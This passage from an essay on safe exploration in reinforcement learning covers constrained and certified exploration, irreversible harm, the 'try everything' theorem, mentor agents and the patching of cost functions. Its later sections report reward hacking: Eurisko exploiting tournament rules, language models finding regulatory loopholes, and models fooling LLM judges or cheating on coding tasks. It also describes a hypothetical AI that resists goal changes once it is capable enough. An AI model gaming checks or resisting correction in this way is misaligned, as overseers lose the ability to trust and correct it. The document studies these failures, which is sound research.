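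They then used the learned policies to guide agents in new tasks. Agents guided by the unconstrained explorer learned quickly but were not much safer than agents that started from scratch. Agents with an overly cautious guide were safe but earned less reward than those that started from scratch. Yang and Spaan's policy improved both reward and safety. Staying far from every limit may therefore reduce the reward earned in later tasks.

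Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable one. Their agent maximises

entropy − β · (amount over the limit)²,

where β is a constant. The penalty is zero everywhere inside the limit, so the agent has no incentive to leave a margin. Just outside the limit, the square makes the penalty tiny. If each unit over the limit is worth 0.8 in extra entropy, the best policy goes over by 0.8/(2β), which is 0.04 for β = 10 and 0.004 for β = 100. In the experiments, a larger β did reduce violations, but it slowed training.

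One test used a grid with four holes in the middle. Each visit to a hole had a cost of 50, each visit to any other square had a cost of −0.001, and the average cost could not exceed zero. That allows about one visit to a hole for every 50,000 visits elsewhere. Wolf and colleagues checked the policies saved during the last 1,000 rounds of training and counted those whose average cost was at most 0.01 over the limit, or about one hole visit in 4,500. With the fixed penalty, 92.43 per cent of the policies passed. With an existing method that adjusts its penalty during training, only 51.01 per cent passed, because the cost kept swinging around the limit.

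In the other main safety test, a cart had to swing up a pole while staying within 2 units of the centre of its track. As entropy rose, the constraint value moved towards the limit. Later policies used more of the permitted track, because going closer to the edge made the swing-up faster. Late in training, 94.49 per cent of policies passed the same check, compared with 53.33 per cent for the method with an adjustable penalty.

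This is the clearest observation of exploration moving towards a boundary, but the agents did not end on it. With β = 200, the final constraint value on the cart task averaged −13.72 against a limit of zero, so much of the allowance was unused. The theorem describes the best possible policy, which these agents may not have found. All the hazards in both studies were listed, so the experiments measure how well agents stay within a correct limit, not what happens when the limit is wrong.

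### Expanding a safe region on purpose

Going near the edge can be a sensible way to find out where the edge is. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) describes a family of methods that start with a small region known to be safe and enlarge it step by step. A safety function q(x) is at least zero wherever x is safe. The agent does not know q in advance, but it can take noisy measurements of it at points it has already certified as safe.

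Each measurement also gives information about nearby places. Let l(z) be a lower bound on q at a certified place z, and let L be the most that q can change per metre. Then a place x is safe if

l(z) − L · distance(x, z) ≥ 0.

Suppose the robot starts 10 metres from the dock, and q falls steadily from 5 at the start to 0 at the edge. The designers know only that q changes by at most 1 per metre. If we ignore noise, the first measurement of 5 certifies the next 5 metres. The robot drives to the end of that stretch, measures 2.5, and certifies another 2.5 metres. The certified region then reaches 8.75 metres, 9.375 metres and so on, approaching the dock without crossing the edge. The robot has to measure near the edge of the certified region because measurements in the middle would not extend it.

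Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their agent never visits a place where q is negative. The proof requires a safe starting region, a q that is smooth to a known degree, and valid error bounds on its measurements. If the designers wrongly assume that q changes by at most 0.25 per metre, the robot concludes from its first measurement that everywhere within 20 metres is safe, and it drives off the dock.

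They also argue that earlier methods spend too much time at the edge because they try to map the whole safe region, whether or not the task requires it. Their algorithm investigates only the places that matter for a proposed decision. In simulations based on maps of Mars, a rover had to find a route without climbing steep slopes. The new algorithm needed 30 per cent as many measurements as an earlier method, which mapped the whole region, to find its first route.

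The error bounds that the proofs require are often too wide to be useful, so researchers commonly replace them with a rule of thumb, as Turchetta and colleagues did in their experiments. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested an earlier algorithm, SafeOpt, with such a rule of thumb. On one randomly generated test function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs visited an unsafe point. The algorithm's limit on how fast the function could change was slightly cautious, so the error bounds were the likely cause.

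Proper bounds restore the guarantee, but they require a limit on how irregular the unknown function is, and designers rarely know that limit. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports significant safety violations when the limit is wrong, and concludes that methods relying on it cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) partly addresses this problem with an algorithm that estimates the limit from data, deliberately erring high, and proves that the algorithm is safe with high probability under the paper's own assumptions.

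A bonus for uncertainty can help expand a safe region. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* gives the agent a fallback policy. The best policy may at first look too risky because the agent's model of the environment is poor. The bonus leads the agent to collect data where the model is uncertain, even if it expects little task reward there. As the model improves, more policies pass the safety test. In five runs on a real remote-controlled car that had to steer around tyres, the agent learned to earn about twice as much reward as the fallback policy and stayed within its cost limit throughout. This is good evidence that novelty-seeking and safety can work together when the cost function covers the relevant hazards.

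### How a certified region can include the lift shaft

These guarantees apply to the safety function that the agent measures. In the Mars simulations, q depended only on the steepness of the ground. A flat patch of soft sand would pass that test easily, even if a real rover would get stuck in it.

The same thing can happen in the warehouse when every assumption holds. Suppose q is the distance to the nearest shelf minus half a metre. The robot starts in an open area with the nearest shelf 6 metres away, so q is 5.5. The distance to a shelf can change by at most 1 metre for each metre the robot moves, so L = 1 is correct. If the robot's distance sensor is also accurate, the method can certify everything within 5.5 metres as safe from a single measurement, including the lift shaft if it is that close. The robot can then fall down the shaft without ever coming within half a metre of a shelf,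 so the theorem's safety guarantee still holds.

Here, the shaft is one of the safest places in the building by the measured safety function, far from any constraint boundary, while a narrow aisle between two shelves is close to the limit. A larger margin would make the robot avoid more aisles but might still leave the shaft certified as safe.

Designers who know about the shaft can add a second safety function for the distance to the nearest drop. This function has to change gradually so that the robot gets some warning as it approaches. A sensor that detects only whether the robot has fallen would read "safe" up to the rim. As Turchetta and colleagues point out, without some regularity in the safety function, an agent cannot tell whether a place is safe before trying it.

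Their method also rules out places from which the agent cannot return safely. This could exclude the shaft even if nobody listed it as a hazard, but only if the robot's map of possible moves shows no way back out.

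## Thorough exploration and harm that cannot be undone

A bonus that fades with repeated visits does not prevent harm that a single visit can cause. In the four-zone example, the robot stopped visiting the unlisted hazard only after six visits, which would be too late if the first visit wrecked it.

The risk also accumulates as the robot explores, because each new place earns the full bonus. Suppose each unexplored place has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal. A robot that explores 100 of them survives with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If it explores 500, its chance of surviving is below 1 per cent.

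Average reward can hide this kind of risk. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1 per cent of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one earns 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually and make no more deliveries.

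A single step can also do more damage than later success can offset. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that sees a new situation on each round and chooses whether to act. Doing nothing gives a reward of zero, while acting gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. In their worst case, the reward for acting falls steadily as situations become less familiar. They prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance from the familiar infinite, an agent that always acts on the first round has an infinite expected loss. Under the less extreme assumption that the average distance is finite, the expected loss is also finite, but it may still exceed what thousands of good rounds could earn.

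### What the ergodicity assumption hides

Much of the theory of exploration avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, explain informally that any mistake there can eventually be forgiven. (Baumann and colleagues mainly use the word differently, to mean that one agent's average reward over a very long run equals the average over many agents.) Assuming that the environment resets after each episode has much the same effect.

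Under this assumption, an algorithm can explore by favouring rarely visited states, because a visit can at worst waste time and reward that the agent can make up later. It would explore the bottom of the lift shaft like any other place, since the assumption implies a route back to the warehouse floor. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. A robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own from a crash.

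Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, compare assuming that an environment is ergodic with the more familiar assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm designed for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse with real noise, but one designed for an ergodic environment may fail catastrophically in a real one, because the assumption of ergodicity rules out catastrophe.

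Without the assumption, an agent needs some other source of information. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent can learn which action is which only by taking one, and that choice is irreversible.

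### Agents that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that a certain kind of thorough explorer eventually causes every event that stays within its reach. The theorem depends on three definitions.

The first is strong asymptotic optimality. Let V^π(h) be the discounted reward that policy π can expect after a history h, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V*(h) be the best that any policy could expect from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate,

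V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history grows longer. The comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up. At the bottom of the shaft, the best possible policy does as badly as any other, so a wrecked robot counts as optimal.

An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with probability above a fixed ε. For example, whenever the robot is in the far aisle, driving forward for ten steps might carry at least a 1 per cent chance of a fall. Even if the robot avoids the aisle, the fall remains accessible if a longer plan could start from elsewhere in the building.

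The No Heaven assumption is that the agent's value never approaches 1 in its actual environment, so it never reaches a point where it can expect almost perfect reward from then on. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as lower rewards keep coming in between.

Under this assumption, the theorem shows that for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or reach a point after which the event is no longer accessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the alternative incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a lot of ability before it could no longer destroy itself. For a particular hazard, the alternative can be harmless, as when workers brick up the lift shaft before the robot falls in.

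The main step in the proof is the "try everything" lemma. Suppose the robot drives through the gate three times, survives, and never does so again. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the fourth drive through the gate, after which every reward is the maximum. Because the robot never makes a fourth attempt, its experience and behaviour are the same in both worlds. In the second world, it keeps passing up the maximum reward and its value stays below 1, so the gap between its value and the best value never closes.

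But a program could simulate the second world, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too. This is a contradiction, so the robot must make a fourth attempt. The same argument applies to the fifth attempt, the sixth and so on without end. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to plans of several steps by adding one step at a time. If the agent completes the first nine steps infinitely often but the tenth only a few times, it keeps stopping one step short of a possible heaven, which leads to the same contradiction.

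The rest is simple probability. The agent carries out the dangerous plan infinitely often, and each attempt causes the event with probability at least ε. After N separate attempts that do not overlap, the probability that the event has still not happened is at most

(1 − ε)^N.

With ε = 0.01, this is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000, and it approaches zero as N grows. The exponent is the number of attempts, however many steps each one takes. The theorem sets no limit on the time between attempts, so the harm could take a very long time to occur.

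### Harms that nobody listed

The proof does not refer to a cost function, so the event could be a fall down the shaft, a spilled drum of solvent or an injury to a passer-by, whether or not the designers thought of it. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined because the result holds for any definition.

Listing a hazard does not protect this kind of agent either, if the listing only subtracts a penalty from its reward. The agent has to try again however badly the last attempt went, because the next one might lead to perfect reward. The theorem therefore differs from the claim that a novelty bonus steers agents towards unlisted hazards in particular, since these agents reach both listed and unlisted hazards. A longer list helps if designers physically block the hazards on it, for example by locking the gate to a shaft, but the agent will still find any shaft that nobody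 knew about.

### Agents that can stop exploring

The theorem does not cover most agents with a novelty bonus, because nobody has guaranteed that they will become optimal in every computable environment. The four-zone robot never enters the listed hazard, so it does not try everything. Even an agent that takes random actions at a slowly falling rate can miss features of its environment that appear only very rarely.

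In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed a theoretical agent with the full guarantee, called Inq, which explores according to how much it expects to learn. Two older agents meet a weaker standard, which requires the gap in value to vanish only on average over time. A similar theorem applies to them for events that stay accessible in a positive fraction of time steps.

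One objection is that real agents do not need such a broad guarantee. In the comments on the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader argued that people can do well without preparing for worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The post's author, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that a good policy exists for the actual world, but replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. This seems right, but how much risk an agent must take then depends on which possibilities it takes seriously, which the theorem does not specify.

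A Bayes-optimal agent makes this choice explicitly. It assigns a probability to each possible world, updates these probabilities as it learns, and maximises its expected reward. Cohen and colleagues show in an example that such an agent may explore early and then stop.

Their agent has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The uncertain action gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the uncertain action always giving 0, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, .... The probability that it gives 1 from the beginning is therefore 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are rescaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5.

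If the agent tries the uncertain action at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of finding a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and returns to the safe action, which gives a value of 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.45 = 0.5875,

which is better than the 0.5 it would get by never trying.

Now suppose that the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The remaining starting steps had a combined prior probability of only 1/204, compared with 1/2 for "never", so the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Even if the agent could count on perfect reward in all the other cases, the value of another attempt would be at most

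(102/103) · 0.45 + (1/103) · 1 ≈ 0.455.

This is below 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. If the uncertain action starts giving reward at step 150, the agent will never find out and will get half the reward it could have. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes a similar "self-confirming trap", in which a cautious agent keeps choosing a safe action and so learns nothing about a better one.

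Stopping protects the agent only if it happens before the harm, which depends on the agent's initial probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents that choose between two options. One gives a reward more often, but in a risky world it can also lose the agent 1,000 points. Bayesian agents with badly wrong initial beliefs treated the world as mostly safe, kept choosing the dangerous option, and had high rates of catastrophe.

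Accurate beliefs about the environment do not supply costs missing from the cost function either. A Bayes-optimal robot has a reason to avoid the lift shaft if it expects a fall to end its deliveries, but it has no such reason to avoid a spill that the cost function does not list and that leaves its reward unchanged.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person or an existing system that its designers trust. Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the environment and the mentor's policy by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

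They prove that the probability that Mentee hands control to the mentor falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. The proof assumes that Mentee considers the mentor's actual policy possible, and that rewards far enough in the future count for little. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep learning much from the mentor forever.

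In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than its mentor while handing over control on about 7 per cent of steps. It also earned more than three agents built to become optimal through their own exploration, which explored until they fell into traps. The test was an easy case because the mentor knew every trap.

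A warehouse worker could steer the robot around the lift shaft even if the designers never listed it as a hazard. A mentor can therefore help against unlisted hazards, but only those the mentor avoids. A worker who does not know that a cleaning fluid is toxic might show the robot how to pour it down a drain. Cohen and colleagues also warn that Mentee's own actions may be unsafe, because it can draw the wrong conclusion from its observations and destroy itself while pursuing reward.

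Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this with an agent that plans for the worst case among its most probable models of the world. Their proof reverses the argument behind the "try everything" lemma. For any event that has never happened, they imagine a world identical to the real one until the event occurs, after which every reward is zero. No observation can rule this world out until the event happens. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps this world among the models it plans for and, with high probability, never causes the event for the first time, though the mentor still might.

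This guarantee covers harms that designers cannot define, as long as a program could detect them within set limits on time and memory. It does not cover harms that have already happened once. The pessimism that prevents new harms can also prevent useful new actions, and the agent requires far too much computation to run except with very simple sets of models.

Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for an agent that asks a mentor for help whenever a situation is too unlike those it has asked about before. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned starting from the same state, so falling into a trap counts as a failure. The average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero over time. The guarantee assumes that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations and that the agent measures similarity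 perfectly.

Progress can be very slow when situations have many dimensions. With n dimensions and T steps, the limit on requests for help grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would allow about 32,000 requests in one dimension and more than 500,000 in ten. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Liaw and Plaut prove that if no mentor is available and every situation is far from familiar, there is no safe way to learn when acting would be worthwhile.

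### Exploring only where return is possible

Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore on its own but require it to be able to return to its starting state. They assume the designers may recall the agent at any moment, and they call a policy δ-safe if the agent could then return with probability at least δ. The agent maximises reward plus an exploration bonus, choosing only among δ-safe policies.

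The probability accounts for the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which the robot is certain that a way back exists but does not know which of two routes it is. They count setting out as unsafe because the robot needs a single return plan that is likely to work whichever route is the way back.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so the method uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. This can make the agent too cautious. In one grid, the way back was blocked for only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square, so the real chance of getting stuck was 20 per cent. The method estimated it at 40 per cent and therefore allowed the move only when δ was 0.6 or lower.

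Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. Without the safety condition, it soon got stuck in a crater. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
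| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Every version with the condition explored more than the one without it, because a rover stuck in a crater learns little more. Loosening the condition let the rover explore more widely but raised the accepted risk that it would never return.

Like the rule in Turchetta and colleagues' method, this condition could keep the warehouse robot out of an unlisted lift shaft, but only if the robot's model shows that it might not get back out.

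A robot that can return to its charging station may still have done harm, such as spilling a drum of solvent. Moldovan and Abbeel's method lets designers add other safety constraints, but the designers have to specify each one.

Designers could instead include the drum's condition in the starting state, so that a robot that had spilled the drum could never fully return to that state. But they would have to think of the drum in advance, along with everything else in the building that the robot might damage. If they included too much, the robot could not open a box of packing tape, because it could never reseal the box exactly as it was.

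## Patching the cost function and the nearest unblocked strategy

Designers cannot anticipate every hazard, so they often patch the cost function as they go. A patch is a penalty or prohibition that they add after noticing or foreseeing a bad behaviour. For example, after a robot falls down a lift shaft, they add a large cost for entering the shaft. The patch lowers the score of that behaviour, and the robot then picks the highest-scoring option that remains.

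Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, argues that when an option is forbidden, the best one left is often very similar and falls just outside the prohibition.

### The happiness example

The article describes a hypothetical AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out people's rubbish. When its programmers give it more computing power, it begins to consider options it could not think of before. The programmers can read its plans and patch its goal before it acts.

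| The system's plan | The programmers' patch |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | A penalty of 100 for giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Penalties for every drug on the official list of prohibited drugs |
| Invent a drug that is not on the list | A penalty for forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine that gives people heroin | The same penalty for machines in general |
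| Pay people to give others heroin | A penalty for any involuntary drugging, with an exception for psychiatric care |
| Advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily | A penalty of 100 for persuading people to use drugs |

After the last patch, the system goes back to taking out the rubbish. It keeps getting more capable until the programmers can no longer change its goal if it resists. Then it finds a plan that no patch covers, which is to alter people's brains so they produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

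In the general pattern, the best available option under the system's objective, U, is X, which the designers dislike. They add a penalty, P, meant to exclude X and everything like it. The best option under U + P is then X′, which is as similar to X as possible without triggering P. For example, suppose heroin scores 90 for happiness, cocaine 85 and jokes 20. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin to −10, and cocaine becomes the best option. Cocaine scores high for the same reason heroin did, and the patch leaves that reason in place. X′ may not appear at once. In the story, the patched system often behaves well until it discovers more options.

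Arbital gives three preconditions for the nearest unblocked strategy problem. The system must search for options that serve a goal, so that blocking one option leads it to another. The domain must be too rich for designers to describe every option similar to the forbidden one. And the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value.

A warehouse robot meets all three preconditions. Noughts and crosses fails the second, because designers who forbid the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. Chess has far too many positions to check, but it fails the third because designers can define a win exactly.

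### Designs that maximise an explicit objective

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the Arbital article that the concern was basically sensible, but he read it as an argument against particular designs, such as an AI that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. A system that maximises X minus an improvised penalty for some bad ways of achieving X looked "totally doomed" to him, for many other reasons too. He therefore thought it unlikely that anyone would build advanced AI that way, and expected most reasonable people to work on better designs.

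Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, answered that he and Christiano might really disagree about whether advanced agents will choose actions by their consequences, or maximise anything over a rich space of options. He expected they would. He thought Christiano was counting on approval agents, which choose the actions that an overseer would rate most highly, and bet that these would also maximise something once someone worked out the design in detail.

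Neither comment settles that question, but the standard agents in safe reinforcement learning do maximise an explicit reward minus a penalty for listed hazards. Christiano's reply gives a reason to expect more advanced systems to be designed differently, but it does not defend the warehouse robot's design.

### Rule changes in a war game

The best-known case of repeated patching comes from Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes how his program Eurisko designed fleets for the game's national tournament. The program altered a fleet, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Each ship had about 50 settings with about ten possible values each, which allowed roughly 10^50 designs.

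Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 large ships with one huge gun each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. Eurisko relied on oddities in the rulebook. Under one rule, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, enough for the ship to fight as before.

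The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that no ordinary enemy could hit. A losing side could leave it at the front, withdraw everything else for repairs and restart the battle. The organisers responded by banning repairs. They also banned another of Eurisko's ideas, fighters that could reach a battle without a carrier.

Lenat describes a third change in a companion article. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships in the rear as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, which could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers made the swap slower for 1982. Lenat reports that the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. Under the new rules, for example, a fleet did better if a damaged ship sank itself, because the ship would otherwise reduce the whole fleet's agility.

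Eurisko won again in 1982. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the organisers had announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament. Afterwards, according to Lenat, they told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time. He stopped entering, so nobody knows whether another round of rule changes would have stopped Eurisko from winning.

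This is good evidence that new rules can create new loopholes, but it only partly fits the Arbital pattern. Most of the ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour, almost the opposite of the year before. Eurisko kept the goal of winning and a general rule that nearly extreme designs work best, but its new strategy was not especially near the old one. The organisers' changes also altered how the game worked, whereas a penalty for entering the lift shaft lowers one score and gives the robot no new options.

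Eurisko also had a lot of help from Lenat, who reviewed its work about every 12 hours of running time, deleted design rules he thought were wrong, and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first win.

### Patching language models

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests patching more systematically. It uses 72 simulated sets of regulations, including 32 made by taking real regulations that authorities had amended to close loopholes and removing the amendments. A language model proposed strategies, a simulator scored the outcomes, and training reinforced the strategies that scored best. Nobody asked the model to look for loopholes. Each time it exploited one, the system wrote a patch and added it to the model's instructions. A strategy that violated any patch earned no reward.

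The trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, compared with 43 per cent for a model that received the growing list of patches but no training. In a simulation of American drug-patent law, the first patches came in roughly the same order as the real reforms of 2003 and 2013, and later ones were restrictions that Congress has debated but not passed.

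For five of the regulations, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Some later strategies were earlier tricks reworded to comply with the patches. The researchers explain that many patches covered the visible form of an exploit and missed the mechanism behind it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly argues that developers need to move beyond improvised patches and address the structural causes.

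Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by factors of up to 20. This delayed the first successful exploit, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes. Increasing a penalty, like raising λ, deters only behaviour that is already penalised.

These results are limited because a language model wrote the patches, and human experts might have written broader ones. Language models also ran the simulator and judged whether a strategy matched a known loophole, though the judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. Most of the best scores came early, which suggests that later loopholes yielded less than the first. The count of loopholes does not show this decline because it can only rise.

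Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied where a model goes after a single patch. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a second model judging its answers. The judges sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket or a bare claim to be correct. The researchers tracked 14 such patterns and calculated each one's exposure, the number of rewarded uses to expect in each training step:

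exposure = 256 · (share of answers that use the pattern) · (chance that the judge accepts it),

where 256 is the number of answers per step. A pattern that appears in 4 per cent of answers and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of about 5.1. One that appears in 0.3 per cent and fools the judge 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited the judge, the first exploit was the pattern with the highest exposure.

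In four further runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one pattern, as a patch would. When the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, the model kept using the same exploit, because it had been relying on a different pattern. The model did switch to another exploit when they blocked the one it had used, but the first takeover came only 10 or 20 steps later in a 300-step run. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs.

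This gives "nearest" a more exact meaning for trained models. The next exploit tends to be one that the model already produces fairly often and that still earns a reward, whether or not it resembles the last one. The evidence is limited, since it comes from four runs with one small model that the researchers had first trained to produce these patterns. Without that training, the model almost never produced them, and it found no exploit in 300 steps.

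Penalties can also work better than the happiness example suggests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tests a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and applies a fixed penalty whenever it detects cheating during training. With larger penalties, the rate of cheating fell from 38 to 15 per cent on one set of tasks not used in training and from 14 to 3 per cent on another, while the model's honest performance kept improving. But the method requires a way to detect cheating during training, and the warehouse's designers have no equivalent way to detect a hazard they have not thought of.

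### Where curiosity leads after a patch

In all these cases, the system moved to a new option because that option served the same goal as the old one. A novelty bonus can also send an agent to an option that nobody has forbidden, even if it has nothing in common with the forbidden one.

Suppose the warehouse robot takes a shortcut through the staff canteen, where it might hit someone. The cost function assigns zero to every place in the table, and the bonus is again 1/√n.

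| Place | Task reward | Visits, n | Score without bonus | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Corridor beside the canteen | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Familiar aisle | 0.3 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Pump room | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

With or without the bonus, the robot chooses the canteen. The designers then add a cost of 1 for entering it, which lowers its score by 5. Without the bonus, the robot moves to the corridor. This is the nearest unblocked strategy, because the corridor is almost as quick and the same people walk through it. With the bonus, the robot goes to the pump room, where it delivers no packages and which is unrelated to the canteen. After one visit, the pump room's score falls to 0.71 and the robot switches to the corridor. The bonus therefore adds a detour to an unfamiliar place but doesn't stop the robot from using the nearest substitute.

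Random network distillation might push the robot further from the canteen than visit counts do. After many trips through the canteen, a similar-looking room would earn little bonus even on a first visit. But if the designers patch the cost function to cover the canteen after a single trip, similar rooms are still fairly new to the robot, and it may well try them.

Designers can use the forbidden behaviour to guess where a reward maximiser will go next. They can ask what made the canteen attractive and look for other places with the same advantage, but that would not lead them to the pump room.

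For a language model, the drives for task reward and for novelty favour different loopholes. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, ordinary training found the exploits that the model already produced often. A bonus for unusual answers might help the model discover loopholes that it would otherwise never try. They did not test such a bonus, and their results suggest that an unusual answer would still have to fool the judge before training on the task reward reinforced it.

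### Ten unlisted zones

Extending the four-zone warehouse example shows how much the timing of patches matters. Suppose the warehouse still has the familiar aisle, A, with a fixed score of 0.4, but now has ten zones missing from the cost function, three of them hazardous. The robot has not entered any of the ten yet. Their visit counts start at 1 because the bonus 1/√n is undefined at zero, so each starts with a score of 1.

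The robot enters all ten zones before it returns to any of them, because an unvisited zone scores 1 and a zone visited once scores 0.71. It therefore meets all three hazards in its first ten moves. If the designers patch each hazardous zone right after the first harmful visit, the robot makes three harmful visits in total. If they wait until it has finished exploring, it visits every zone six times, and 18 of its 60 visits do harm.

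| When the designers patch each hazard | Harmful visits | Harmless visits to new zones |
|---|---|---|
| After the first harm | 3 | 42 |
| After the third harm | 9 | 42 |
| After exploration ends | 18 | 42 |

Quick patching prevents 15 of the 18 harmful visits, and the robot still makes all 42 harmless ones. It cannot prevent the first visit to each of the three hazards. Patching one hazard does not keep the robot out of the other two, and the robot may reach them slightly sooner as a result.

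Quick patching also depends on somebody noticing. The recorded cost is zero in all ten zones, so the harm has to come to light in some other way, such as a complaint or a broken shelf. If people notice each harmful visit with probability q and patch the zone at once, the expected number of harmful visits to each hazard is

(1 − (1 − q)^6) / q.

With q = 0.5, this gives about 5.9 harmful visits across the three hazards. With q = 0.1, it gives about 14.1, not much better than waiting until the end. Patching therefore works best on obvious harms, such as a wrecked robot, and poorly on slow ones, such as a leak.

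A robot without the bonus stays in A, where it earns 0.3. It does no harm, but it exposes none of the three hazards, so the cost function stays as incomplete as before. If the designers later offer a reward of 1 for fetching packages from one of the hazardous zones, the robot will drive in. Curiosity is therefore useful in a simulator, where a fall does no damage, but in a real building each discovery has to be worth the damage it causes. Game companies use curious agents to find bugs for much the same reason that they are useful in simulators.

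### When patching can end

In a closed domain, patches can eventually cover every hazard. Suppose there are K unlisted hazards. If somebody notices each one the first time it causes harm, each patch keeps the robot away from the hazard that prompted it, and no patch creates a new hazard, the robot makes at most K harmful visits. In the ten-zone warehouse, K is 3. If one of the three hazards wrecks the robot beyond repair, exploration ends, and a patch can protect only its replacement.

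Now suppose the warehouse opens ten new zones every month, three of them hazardous. Even if the designers patch every hazard at the first harm, the robot will make 36 harmful visits a year for as long as the building keeps growing. The robot also seeks out the new zones, because each earns the full bonus.

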